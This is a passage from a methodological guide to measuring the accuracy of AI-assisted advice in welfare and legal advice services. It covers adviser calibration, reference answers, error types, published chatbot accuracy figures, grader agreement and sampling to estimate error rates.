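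Length can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge, from a language model's explanation alone, how likely its answer was to be correct. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

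The researchers used the *AUC* (area under the curve) to measure how well participants could tell correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers. The models were old, such as GPT-3.5, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so they were more like trainees than supervisors.

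Source passages may reassure people in the same way. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who saw passages from a search were more confident than people who saw only a model's explanation, whether or not they judged the claim correctly.

An AI's confident tone can also make readers more confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence the AI expressed. The effect persisted after the AI's help ended, and immediate feedback on participants' answers only partly reduced it.

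Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events such as a camping trip. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 300 participants to receive AI advice or none, and those who received it became more confident in both themselves and the AI. In another, 200 participants chose whether to see the advice, from which the researchers had secretly removed a key step. Plans made with the advice covered 55% of a model answer, compared with 27% for plans made without it. But only 15% of plans made with the advice included the missing step, compared with 30% of those made without it. Participants' confidence beforehand made no difference to whether they included the step.

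The draft in the benefit case has the same fault. It gives a fuller answer but leaves something out. The experiment is weaker than it looks, though, because the people who asked for advice may have differed from those who declined it. Self-confidence also rose more among those who declined, the reverse of what happened when the researchers assigned the advice at random.

Professional knowledge doesn't reliably prevent misplaced confidence. Magesh and colleagues point to a trial in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote code with more security flaws than those without one, and were more confident that their code had none. In studies described in the section on testing reviewers, caseworkers' opinion of a chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and doctors rated drafts as safe while missing errors in them.

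Other experiments found little or no effect on confidence. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *External AI Chatbot Trial For presentations* (2024), about 5,000 UK adults used government web pages to answer questions about two problems, a rent dispute and a child's constipation. Some also had a chatbot. Of those with the pages alone, 78% were confident that their answers were accurate, compared with 75% to 79% of those with a chatbot, depending on its design. Those with a chatbot did find the task easier.

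In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well with AI help (an AUC of 0.70) and without it (0.75). Chance could easily explain the difference. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the style of an AI's explanation made no substantial difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, but the match was better for census data than for data on students.

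We can't predict from these experiments how a tool will affect the confidence of a particular group of advisers, or whether their accuracy will change in the same direction, so a service has to measure both.

### Checking confidence against results

A survey at the end of a pilot collects one opinion from each adviser, which nobody can match to particular answers. For confidence to be informative, advisers need to record it for every answer. After each call, the adviser enters the probability, from 0 to 100%, that an expert who knew all the client's facts would judge the final answer correct. Independent experts then score a random sample of the answers without seeing the advisers' estimates.

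If advisers are well *calibrated*, about 80% of the answers they are 80% confident in will be correct. Here are 200 answers from an invented office whose advisers use an AI tool.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Actual accuracy | Stated minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 82 | 82% | +13 points |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | +5 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | −5 points |
| All (average 83.5%) | 200 | 153 | 76.5% | +7 points |

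These advisers are overconfident, mostly when they feel surest. The average gap, weighted by number of answers and ignoring plus and minus signs, is 9 points. Steyvers and colleagues use this measure and call it *expected calibration error*. With 100 answers in the top row, the true accuracy there probably lies between 73% and 88%, so luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The 40 answers in the 60% row are too few to show whether those advisers are underconfident or did well by chance that month.

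The table can also help the office decide which answers a supervisor should recheck. The 40 answers about which advisers felt least sure contain 14 of the 47 wrong answers, while 40 picked at random would contain about nine, so rechecking the least sure answers helps a little. But 18 wrong answers are among those rated at 95%, where no adviser would think of asking for a second look.

Comparing the table with results from a control group tests the tool's effect. Suppose advisers without the tool state 71.5% confidence on average and are right 75% of the time. The tool has then raised confidence by 12 percentage points and accuracy by 1.5, so advisers are slightly underconfident without it and overconfident with it. A survey would have recorded only the rise in confidence, and its readers would have judged the tool a success.

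The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, sums up the whole table in one number:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and an adviser who always says 50% scores 0.25. An adviser who says 95% scores 0.0025 when she is right and 0.9025 when she is wrong. For the invented office, the sum runs as follows.

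| Stated confidence | From correct answers | From wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 82 × 0.0025 | 18 × 0.9025 | 16.45 |
| 80% | 45 × 0.04 | 15 × 0.64 | 11.40 |
| 60% | 26 × 0.16 | 14 × 0.36 | 9.20 |
| All | | | 37.05 |

Dividing 37.05 by 200 gives a score of 0.185. The 18 confident errors account for 44% of it.

The advisers' score of 0.185 is slightly worse than the 0.180 they would get by ignoring the individual case and saying 76.5% every time. The office would lose nothing by replacing their stated confidence with that average. If the advisers kept their three groups but stated the true accuracy of each, they would score 0.176, so they have some sense, though not much, of which answers are likely to be wrong. Their AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.59, about what Steyvers and colleagues found when people without expertise judged a model's ordinary explanations.

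The score also gives advisers a reason to state their confidence honestly. An adviser who thinks she has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.27, which is worse, if she says 95%. That incentive disappears if managers use the stated confidence figures in appraisals instead of the scores, because staff will learn to enter 95% whatever they believe. Brier scores also can't be compared fairly between offices that handle different questions. An office that gets 95% of easy questions right can score below 0.05 by saying 95% every time, without any insight into which answers are wrong.

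Asking staff how confident they are both before and after they see a draft gives more information than asking once. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants judged which colour of dot was most common on a screen and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence rating, and could revise both their answer and their own rating. A trainee could also record a provisional answer and a rating before the reviewed draft arrives, if the client's call allows it. In the benefit case, the trainee might be 40% sure beforehand that the woman is out of time and 90% sure afterwards. If scoring shows many such jumps towards wrong answers, the tool has made staff more confident in errors.

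Changing the wording of drafts may help with this. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues lost confidence when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy, participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, but the answers they chose themselves were no more accurate. This was presumably because they could doubt an answer without knowing a better one, whereas a trainee with the same doubt can ask a supervisor.

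### What confidence is good for

Confidence can be worth having for its own sake. According to SCVO, Caddy's makers wanted it to build adviser confidence, so the trial's first result is a success by that measure. Confidence may also help clients, since a trainee who knows the rule on late requests but doubts herself may hedge so much that the client gives up. But it does harm when the answer is wrong, because a client who hears it from a confident adviser has less reason to ask anyone else.

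In training, the useful cases are those where a trainee's confidence doesn't match their accuracy. A supervisor can correct the misunderstood rule when a trainee is sure but wrong, while a trainee who is right but unsure mainly needs reassurance. Stanford Law School describes plans for Caddy's developers to find gaps in advisers' knowledge from the questions they ask, and to create virtual clients for practice calls. Trainers would know the right answer to each practice call in advance, so they could collect calibration figures with little effort and no risk to a real client.

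Confidence and satisfaction may also affect whether staff stay. In Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector*, Peg Alexander, who runs the Money Advice Liaison Group, lists the loss of experienced advisers among the problems technology alone cannot solve. Citizens Advice is short of supervisors, and trainees who feel supported may stay long enough to become one. A survey is the right way to measure job satisfaction, since only the staff know how they feel. In the DWP survey, 65% of Copilot users said they felt more fulfilled at work. For retention, an office can record how many trainees leave in their first year and how long the others take to handle calls alone.

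That last figure should be read alongside a test of competence. If confidence outlasts the AI's help, as it did in Li's experiment, a trainee who has used Caddy for six months may feel ready to work alone before she is. Her supervisor could check whether she is ready by giving her practice questions with Caddy switched off.

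## Deciding whether an answer is correct

The miss rate, the residual error rate and the Brier score all depend on someone deciding which answers are correct. Experienced advisers can disagree about the same draft, often because they have pictured different clients or expect different amounts of detail. An evaluator can prevent most of these disagreements by having experts write reference answers first.

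### Writing a reference answer

Experts should write reference answers before they read any drafts, because a fluent draft can influence their idea of what belongs in the answer. For the woman with the six-week-old letter, a reference answer might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Client's facts | The Department for Work and Pensions refused her Personal Independence Payment in a letter dated 24 August 2026. She spent five of the six weeks since then in hospital. She has not yet asked the department to look again. |
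| Jurisdiction | England. (Scotland has its own disability benefit, with different time limits.) |
| Date of advice | 5 October 2026 |
| Rule | Regulations 5 and 6 of the Universal Credit, Personal Independence Payment, Jobseeker's Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance (Decisions and Appeals) Regulations 2013 |
| Must say | The normal one-month limit has passed. She can still ask, up to thirteen months after the decision, if she has a good reason. She should ask now and explain the hospital stay. |
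| Must not say | She is too late. She has to make a new claim instead. The department is certain to accept a late request. |
| Need not say | How to appeal to a tribunal if the department does not change its decision |

The "must say" row matters most, because graders use it to check for the sentence on late requests. The last row stops graders from failing a short, sound answer just because they would have added more.

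A second expert should check each reference answer. If the two experts cannot agree on the right advice, the question usually lacks a fact they need. It is better to add that fact than to drop the question, because dropping every disputed question would make the test easier than the staff's actual work.

Graders evaluating a service like Caddy need both the trainee's question and the client's full circumstances, because the question may leave out an important fact, such as a hospital stay that caused the client to miss a deadline. In that case, the best possible draft asks why the client missed the deadline. Graders can score the draft against the question as typed to measure how well the system did, and the final answer against the full circumstances to determine whether the client received correct advice.

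### Kinds of error

Graders should record the type of error as well as the verdict, because different errors need different remedies. Three of the examples below come from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that tested how language models answer questions about government services.

| Error | Example | Where the grader looks |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A parent hears that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. It does not. | The rule |
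| Omission | The draft gives the one-month limit but not the rule on late requests. | The "must say" list |
| Right rule, wrong facts | A pregnant woman hears that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland, where it is not. | The client's facts and jurisdiction |
| Outdated rule | The draft describes a way of submitting a form that no longer works. | The date |
| Failure to ask | A small charity hears the standard Self Assessment tax deadline, although its deadline depends on its legal form. | The facts nobody supplied |
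| Failure to refer | A Canadian federal service tries to answer a question about driving licences, which are a provincial matter. | Who is responsible |

A grader who checks a draft only against its source can miss an outdated rule in that source. During trials of AI Answers, a chatbot for Canadian federal websites, the employment department found that its own pages gave outdated instructions for submitting forms, according to the Canada.ca Experience Office.

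Some questions call for a clarifying question or a referral instead of an answer, so failures to ask or refer need to be counted separately. In a demonstration from Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), the chatbot correctly responded to "I am having problems signing into my account" by asking which account, and correctly referred a driving-licence question to the provinces. But a service could avoid almost all false statements by referring everyone elsewhere, so an accuracy figure should be reported with the share of questions answered.

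### What GOV.UK Chat's 90% counts

GOV.UK Chat answers the public in the UK government's app without a reviewer, so users receive every error it makes. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its accuracy rose from an early benchmark of 76% to 90%.

The team judges its chatbot on six criteria, which the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out:

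- groundedness (the reply keeps to the GOV.UK content that the search found)
- relevance and answer rate
- factual accuracy
- factual completeness
- reliability
- reputational safety

The benefit draft would pass on groundedness, relevance and factual accuracy, because everything in it is true and comes from GOV.UK, but it would fail on completeness. Whether it counts as correct therefore depends on which criteria the headline figure includes.

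GOV.UK Chat's assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. The Government Digital Service explains that many "inaccurate" answers dealt with some parts of a question but not others. A service that counted only false statements as errors would report higher accuracy for the same answers.

The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The team does not say whether the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered. If it does, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). The team used both experts and automated tools to judge answers. It reviewed 1,338 answers from its test in the app but does not say whether the 90% comes from that sample.

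In May 2026, the week the chatbot went live, Dan Neidle of the think tank Tax Policy Associates asked it whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare, a government top-up for working parents. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, it replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". The scheme has a limit of £100,000, so the reply contains a false statement as well as an omission.

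The conclusion may still have been right, because the scheme excludes parents who expect an income of more than £100,000 and the pay rise would take Neidle to exactly that. A grader whose answer key contained only "still eligible" would pass the reply, but one with a "must not say" list would correctly fail it, because a parent who believed it could accept a small bonus and lose the whole top-up. The limit also applies to income after certain deductions, such as pension contributions, so a good reply would have asked about those.

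Neidle also asked about tax on two MacBooks he might sell on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot replied that it depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax, which he called "stupid" because that tax doesn't apply to a MacBook. This error is closer to applying a real rule to the wrong facts. A grader should check whether an answer correctly tells people how the rule applies to them, because that is what people who type in their salary want to know, even though the government says the chatbot provides information and not guidance.

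Neidle's test is consistent with the 90% accuracy figure. If one answer in ten is inaccurate, anyone who asks ten typical questions has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer, and a tax expert looking for faults will have a higher chance. His test also provides evidence that the inaccurate answers are not all harmless partial answers.

### What Canada's 95% counts

In the first trial of AI Answers, experts evaluated 800 questions and found 95% accuracy in English and 94% in French (Canadian Digital Service, *AI Answers*, 2025). The Canada.ca Experience Office later published results from three trials.

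| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Answers evaluated | 800 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Answers with errors | 6% | 5% | not given |
| "Golden" answers (fully correct and useful) | 66% | 80.5% | not given |

Accuracy and errors add up to 100%, so "accurate" seems to mean that the graders found no error. In the first trial, 28% of answers contained no error but were not fully correct and useful. If the Canadian team had counted only golden answers, it would have reported 66% accuracy in that trial and 80.5% later. That rule would be stricter than GOV.UK Chat's in one respect, because the Canadian graders also wanted answers improved when the link led to a general topic page. The reported figures of 95% and 90% don't show which chatbot gives better answers.

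The number of answers behind the first result is also unclear. A count of 800 would be 45% of the 1,763 questions, but in the same account, the share evaluated in the first trial is 13%, or about 230. The smaller number is consistent with the overall figure of 30% of questions evaluated by experts across the three trials. With 230 answers, the 94% result has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The one-point gap between English and French means little with either count.

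Some difficult questions never reached the graders. In June 2025, 12% of questions were only one or two words long, so the team blocked very short ones in July. It also cut the maximum length from 400 characters to 260, partly because longer questions were often confusing. These limits are sensible for a chatbot, but the accuracy figure then covers only questions that meet them. Advisers can't impose a 260-character limit on callers who need to explain an eviction.

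A test also becomes less useful when its answers enter the system being tested. According to the Canada School of Public Service, AI Answers draws on previous questions and on golden answers that experts have validated. This should improve the service, but if evaluators later grade the chatbot on the same questions, they will partly measure whether it can repeat an approved answer. They therefore need to keep some questions out of the system.

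### Where test questions come from

Testing on live questions shows how a service performs on its actual workload, but each question needs its own reference answer, and serious errors on rare subjects may not appear for months. A fixed test set lets evaluators compare systems on the same questions. Three recent test sets used different methods, which affect what their scores mean.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme formerly called food stamps, and used some of them in an experiment with caseworkers. They started from official quality control data, which records the mistakes that reviewers find in states' SNAP cases. They chose errors that agency staff often made between 2017 and 2022 and had GPT-4 write five scenarios for each combination of what was wrong and how it was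 wrong. According to the team's dataset page, *SNAP_scenarios*, quality control auditors selected the questions from more than 3,400 candidates. At least two auditors confirmed every answer. The team has released 500 questions and held back 270 in case a model has already seen the public ones.

Starting from recorded mistakes concentrates the test on subjects that staff get wrong. A score on the set therefore doesn't estimate the error rate in an ordinary week, and the caseworkers thought only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. The data covers the accuracy of benefit amounts, so it probably misses errors that never result in a payment, such as telling an eligible family not to apply.

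Multiple-choice questions also hide omissions. In one example that the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate, a full-time student cares for a three-year-old, and the correct option states that carers of children under six are exempt from the student rule. Someone answering the question only has to recognise the exemption, whereas an adviser has to think of it. When the researchers removed the options from 89 questions, the accuracy of a chatbot built for caseworkers fell from 85% to 76%.

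Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) also covers SNAP, but its 459 scenarios require written answers. Policy experts validated a list of about seven criteria for each scenario, much like a "must say" list. The score is the share of criteria met across all answers, not the share of answers that are correct. The leading model in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 77%. If a model met each criterion 77% of the time and its failures were independent, it would meet all seven in 16% of answers. Real failures cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but it could still be far below 77%.

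One sample question is how long unspent benefits stay on a client's card in Missouri after her eligibility ends. States can remove money either 274 days after the card was last active or 274 days after each deposit, and according to the question's notes, Missouri uses the second rule. The model replied that it could not confirm which rule Missouri uses, and advised spending each deposit within nine months. A client who did so would not lose benefits under either rule. The writer of a reference answer should decide beforehand whether safe advice is enough when the model admits that it cannot confirm the rule.

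The largest set is CitizenQuery-UK, which Majithia, Shinde and colleagues built for the ODI from 2,781 GOV.UK pages (*The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, 2026). A language model wrote 22,066 questions with expected answers, imitating how people ask for help on sites such as Reddit. Three people checked the same sample of 100 question-answer pairs twice, so no human has verified most of the reference answers. The researchers acknowledge that these answers also go out of date as GOV.UK changes.

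To score a reply, software splits it into separate claims and checks whether the expected answer supports each one. If the reply makes *C* claims, the expected answer contains *K* facts, and it supports *S* of the claims, then

precision *P* = *S* / *C*,

recall *R* = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1,

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

This formula can miss the error in the benefit case. Suppose the expected answer contains four facts: she can ask the department to look again, the normal limit is one month from the date on the letter, the department can accept a late request for a good reason, and a long hospital stay can be a good reason. A draft makes four claims: you can challenge the decision, you do so by asking the department to look again, the normal limit is one month, and the month starts on the date on the letter. The first two facts support all four claims, so *S*, *C* and *K* are all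 4 and the draft gets a perfect score without mentioning late requests. To detect omissions, an evaluator should instead count the expected facts that the draft covers, which here is two out of four.

Replies also earn little credit in this set for asking a question or referring the person elsewhere. The researchers instructed the model that wrote the expected answers not to defer unnecessarily to other authorities. If a reply points out a mistaken assumption without answering the question, they count it as an abstention and leave it out of the accuracy score. For example, if the woman asked how to make a new claim because she wrongly thought she was too late to challenge the old decision, the most useful reply would be that she isn't too late, but it wouldn't count towards the score.

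### What a live call adds

Test questions usually state the relevant facts and little else, whereas clients leave facts out, misremember dates, and ask about the solution they have already chosen. In Child Poverty Action Group's webinar *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector*, Baljit Badesha of Nucleus Legal Advice described clients who have researched debt relief orders, which can write off the debts of people with few assets, and arrive set on getting one. Advisers then have to ask about the client's tenancy and landlord, because an order can put a home at risk. A draft that correctly explained how to apply would pass a test on debt relief orders, but a client who followed it could lose her home.

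Models' average score on Public Benefits Bench rose by about 24.5 points when they could exchange several messages with a simulated client, compared with 4.5 points when they could search the web. Some of the larger gain may come from how the client was simulated. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, the simulated client's notes resemble a marking list and include the notice that clients should receive before they lose benefits. Real clients don't know what a complete answer contains, so they are less likely to ask for the missing parts.

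A service can make its test cases more like its real work by building them from its own calls. Staff remove names and identifying details but keep the irrelevant facts, the confusion and the order in which the client told the story. A colleague then plays the client and reveals certain facts, such as the hospital stay, only if the adviser asks. These cases take longer to prepare and run than written questions, so most services will manage only a few dozen. They are still the best way to find where advisers fail to ask for relevant facts.

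### Two graders and a third

Even with a reference answer, graders have to judge whether a loosely worded sentence satisfies it. Two experts should therefore grade each answer without knowing each other's verdict, whether AI helped write the answer, or whether a reviewer approved it. A third expert should settle any disagreements. Several disagreements about one question often mean that its reference answer is unclear. Someone should then rewrite the reference answer, and the graders should regrade every answer to that question.

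Suppose two graders mark 200 answers from an invented service.

| | Grader B: correct | Grader B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: correct | 150 | 18 | 168 |
| Grader A: wrong | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. That sounds better than it is, because two people who both mark most answers correct will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

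κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Grader A marks 84% of answers correct and grader B 81%. By chance they would both say "correct" 0.84 × 0.81 = 68% of the time and both say "wrong" 0.16 × 0.19 = 3% of the time, for a total of 71%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.48. The graders have achieved about half of the agreement that chance left available.

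The table also shows that the two graders agreed on only 20 of the 50 answers that at least one of them marked wrong. Before the third expert steps in, the service's error rate is 16% or 19%, depending on which grader's marks are used.

Kappa can also be low when graders rarely disagree. Suppose two graders both mark 188 answers correct and two wrong, and disagree on ten, with each grader marking five of the ten wrong. They agree on 95% of answers, but kappa is only 0.26. Because so few answers are marked wrong, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Evaluators should publish the table of counts alongside kappa, and base both on the grades given before any disagreements were settled.

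### AI graders

Experts are expensive, so many evaluators have a language model grade the answers. They should test an AI grader on a sample that experts have also graded. Vals AI compared four models' grades with those of SNAP experts on criteria from 20 answers and chose Claude Opus 4.7 as its grader. The counts Vals AI published add up to 122, although the company gives the total as 124.

| | Expert: criterion met | Expert: criterion not met |
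|---|---|---|
| AI grader: criterion met | 67 | 7 |
| AI grader: criterion not met | 15 | 33 |

The AI grader agreed with the experts on 82% of these 122 criteria (kappa 0.61). It was stricter overall, passing 61% of the criteria while the experts passed 67%, so the benchmark may understate how well models do. But it also passed seven of the 40 criteria that the experts failed. An evaluator who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can correct for both, as the section on estimating error rates explains.

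This check covers only twenty answers, and Vals AI does not report how often two SNAP experts agree with each other. Without that figure, nobody knows whether 0.61 is close to the best possible. Newer Claude models also lead the leaderboard, which a Claude model grades. This may be because they are better, or because models can favour answers that resemble their own, a risk that Majithia and colleagues acknowledge for the Llama model in their study. The other three candidate graders agreed with the experts almost as often, so Vals AI could have one of them regrade a sample.

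Majithia and colleagues also compared their AI grader with people and describe the agreement as strong, but they do not give the counts, so readers cannot calculate kappa or see which mistakes the grader made. For an advice service, the most important mistake is passing an answer that omits something essential. An evaluator can test for this by deleting one "must say" sentence from each of 50 sound answers and counting how many the AI grader still passes.

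### Audits that advice services already run

Advice services checked quality long before they had AI. Citizens Advice offices assess samples of their own case records, and the national organisation checks some of the assessments. The Legal Aid Agency, which pays for legal aid in England and Wales, gets experienced lawyers to read a sample of a provider's files and rate its work on a five-point scale, from excellence to failure in performance. The Advice Quality Standard, which the Advice Services Alliance runs, is a quality mark for a whole organisation, and parts of it cover matters such as how clients reach the service.

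These schemes supply people who already know how to judge advice, along with files, sampling routines and agreed criteria, but they don't measure an error rate. A lawyer can fairly rate a file as competent even if one letter in it gives a wrong date, and an organisation can earn a quality mark while some of its advisers give bad answers. File reviewers also depend on what the adviser wrote down, so if nobody asked about a client's hospital stay, the file will still look complete.

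The American SNAP reviews are a better model for recording errors. According to Gosciak and colleagues, reviewers classify each error by which part of the case was wrong, how it was wrong and why. Causes on the agency's side include disregarding reported information, applying a policy incorrectly and failing to follow up on incomplete information. These closely match three errors in advice, which are applying a rule to the wrong facts, misstating the rule and failing to ask for missing information.

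An outside auditor can also grade a chatbot, and may find it much less accurate than the team that built it reports. Escoto, of the radio station CJME, reports that Canada's Auditor General found that an older scripted chatbot at the tax agency was correct only about a third of the time.

An office that already reviews files could adapt that process by drawing cases at random from all its work, with and without AI, and not telling the assessors which cases involved AI. For each case, the assessors would write a reference answer from the client's facts before reading the advice, then record whether the advice was correct and what kind of error they found. Where the service keeps recordings and has permission to use them, the assessors should also listen to some of the calls, because a file contains only the facts someone wrote down.

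## Estimating how many final answers are wrong

Having experts grade every answer is too expensive, so a service has to grade a sample and use it to estimate how many answers are wrong overall. Suppose advisers at an advice network gave clients 10,000 answers in three months with the help of an AI tool. Supervisors approved 8,000 of the drafts unchanged and edited or rejected the other 2,000.

### Drawing the sample

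The network first sets the period, here April to June, and counts one answer for each question a client brought. Counting calls could treat three wrong answers as one, because a single call can cover rent arrears, a benefit claim and an energy bill. Counting drafts could count the same wrong answer twice, because an adviser may ask the tool twice about the same problem. Any answers that reached clients before anyone reviewed the draft form a third group.

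Next, the network needs a record of what each client was told. The approved draft is the easiest to retrieve, but it may not match what the client heard, since a trainee may have left out the rule on late requests while explaining a correct draft. The record is the text sent for a letter or email, and the recording or transcript for a call, if the service keeps one. Some conversations will have left no record. These may differ from the rest, for example because more of them were face to face, so the network should report how many there were and on which subjects. Graders can also score the approved draft, which gives the residual error rate and shows whether an error began in the draft or in the retelling.

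After the period ends, the network uses random numbers to select 200 answers from the first group and 100 from the second. It samples the groups separately because their errors arise in different ways. After a rejection in Caddy, for example, the trainee writes the client's answer using the supervisor's comments, without an approved text to work from.

The graders then receive all 300 in one shuffled pile, without seeing the supervisor's decisions, and mark each against its reference answer. Hiding earlier verdicts matters even when they came from a machine. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), people checked an AI grader's work on a form that showed its verdict, and according to the paper, this biased their labels towards that verdict.

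| Draft | Answers | Graded | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved unchanged | 8,000 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 480 |
| Edited or rejected | 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 22 | 6.8% | 680 |

The last step is to weight each group's error rate by its share of the service's answers, which gives 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 10% = 6.8%. Dividing the 22 errors by the 300 graded answers gives 7.3%, which is too high because the second group makes up a third of the sample but only a fifth of the service's answers.

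Chance affects all of these figures. The 95% interval, from a method that captures the true value in about 95 samples out of 100, runs from about 3.5% to 10.2% for the first group and from 5.5% to 17.4% for the second. For the weighted rate, write *W* for a group's share of all answers, *p* for its error rate in the sample and *n* for the number graded:

standard error = √(*W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

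The standard error here is 1.47 percentage points, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate runs from about 3.9% to 9.7%. That corresponds to between 390 and 970 clients' questions with a wrong answer. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as much grading.

The formula assumes that errors occur independently. If eight of the 22 errors came from one supervisor who had misunderstood one rule, the sample holds less information than its size suggests, and the interval is too narrow. A *cluster bootstrap* allows for this. The network draws supervisors at random from its list, with repeats, pools their graded answers and recalculates the rate, repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the new interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method on reviews of scientific papers and redrew whole papers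 10,000 times. The method works poorly with only a handful of supervisors.

### Why rejected drafts and complaints mislead

Most services already closely review the drafts supervisors rejected and the answers clients complained about. This helps them find errors, but they can't estimate the total number of errors from these cases alone. If the network had graded only the edited or rejected group, it would have reported an error rate of 10% and missed the other 480 wrong answers, about 70% of the total.

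Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the more reliable check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical case in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Among people with biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling up the biopsy results to all 500 people gives about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan found about 67 of 117, or 57%.

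For "scan" read "supervisor", and for "biopsy" read "expert grading". A supervisor who appears to miss 9% of wrong drafts is missing 43%.

Weighting removes the bias, but the corrected figure is still imprecise. In the same example, if the biopsies of people with normal scans had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected result would have risen from 77% to 87%. An advice service has the same problem when it estimates a miss rate from live work, because graders find few wrong drafts among the approved ones. Testing reviewers on drafts with known errors, the subject of the next section, avoids this problem.

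Both groups also need to be graded to the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is when its positive results get a better reference check than its negative ones. The network would introduce the same bias if a specialist graded the rejected drafts and a colleague skimmed the approved ones.

Automatic flags can be a worse guide than supervisors' rejections. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their own company's assistant for ordering food and drink. Its automatic quality check flagged nothing in 100 simulated conversations, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI grader wrote notes about suspected faults in 125. Its scoring form had no category for most of these faults, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice", and the check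 that could fail a conversation did not use those scores. Errors in advice could be overlooked the same way if an AI grader's form has categories for accuracy and tone but none for omissions.

Complaints depend on clients finding out that the advice was wrong. The woman who is wrongly told that she is too late to challenge her benefit decision has no reason to complain, while a client who got correct but unwelcome advice may well complain. Voluntary reports of drug side effects have a similar problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites regulatory guidance that advises against using such reports to work out how common a side effect is. Complaints still deserve investigation, since one may uncover a mistake that reached dozens of people.

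### Sampling risky topics more heavily

Suppose 800 of the 8,000 answers from approved drafts concern time limits, where a mistake can harm a client most. A random sample of 200 answers would include about 20 of them. If three of those were wrong, the interval for the error rate in time-limit advice would run from 5% to 36%, which is too wide to act on.

The network can instead grade 100 answers about time limits and 100 about everything else. Each graded answer then represents a different number of the network's answers depending on which group it is from.

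| Answers from approved drafts | Total | Graded | Each stands for | Wrong | Estimated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits | 800 | 100 | 8 | 15 | 120 |
| Everything else | 7,200 | 100 | 72 | 5 | 360 |
| All | 8,000 | 200 | | 20 | 480 |

The estimate for approved drafts is still 480 wrong out of 8,000, or 6%, although 10% of the graded answers were wrong. The network now also knows that time-limit advice is wrong between 9% and 23% of the time. However, the overall figure for approved drafts is less precise. Its margin grows from about 3.3 points either way to 3.9, because each error found among the ordinary answers now counts as 72 errors in the estimate.

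The weights are valid only if the network knows the topic of all 8,000 answers before grading begins and every answer has some chance of selection. If staff label answers by topic only after seeing which ones were wrong, the weights are invalid.

### When graders make mistakes

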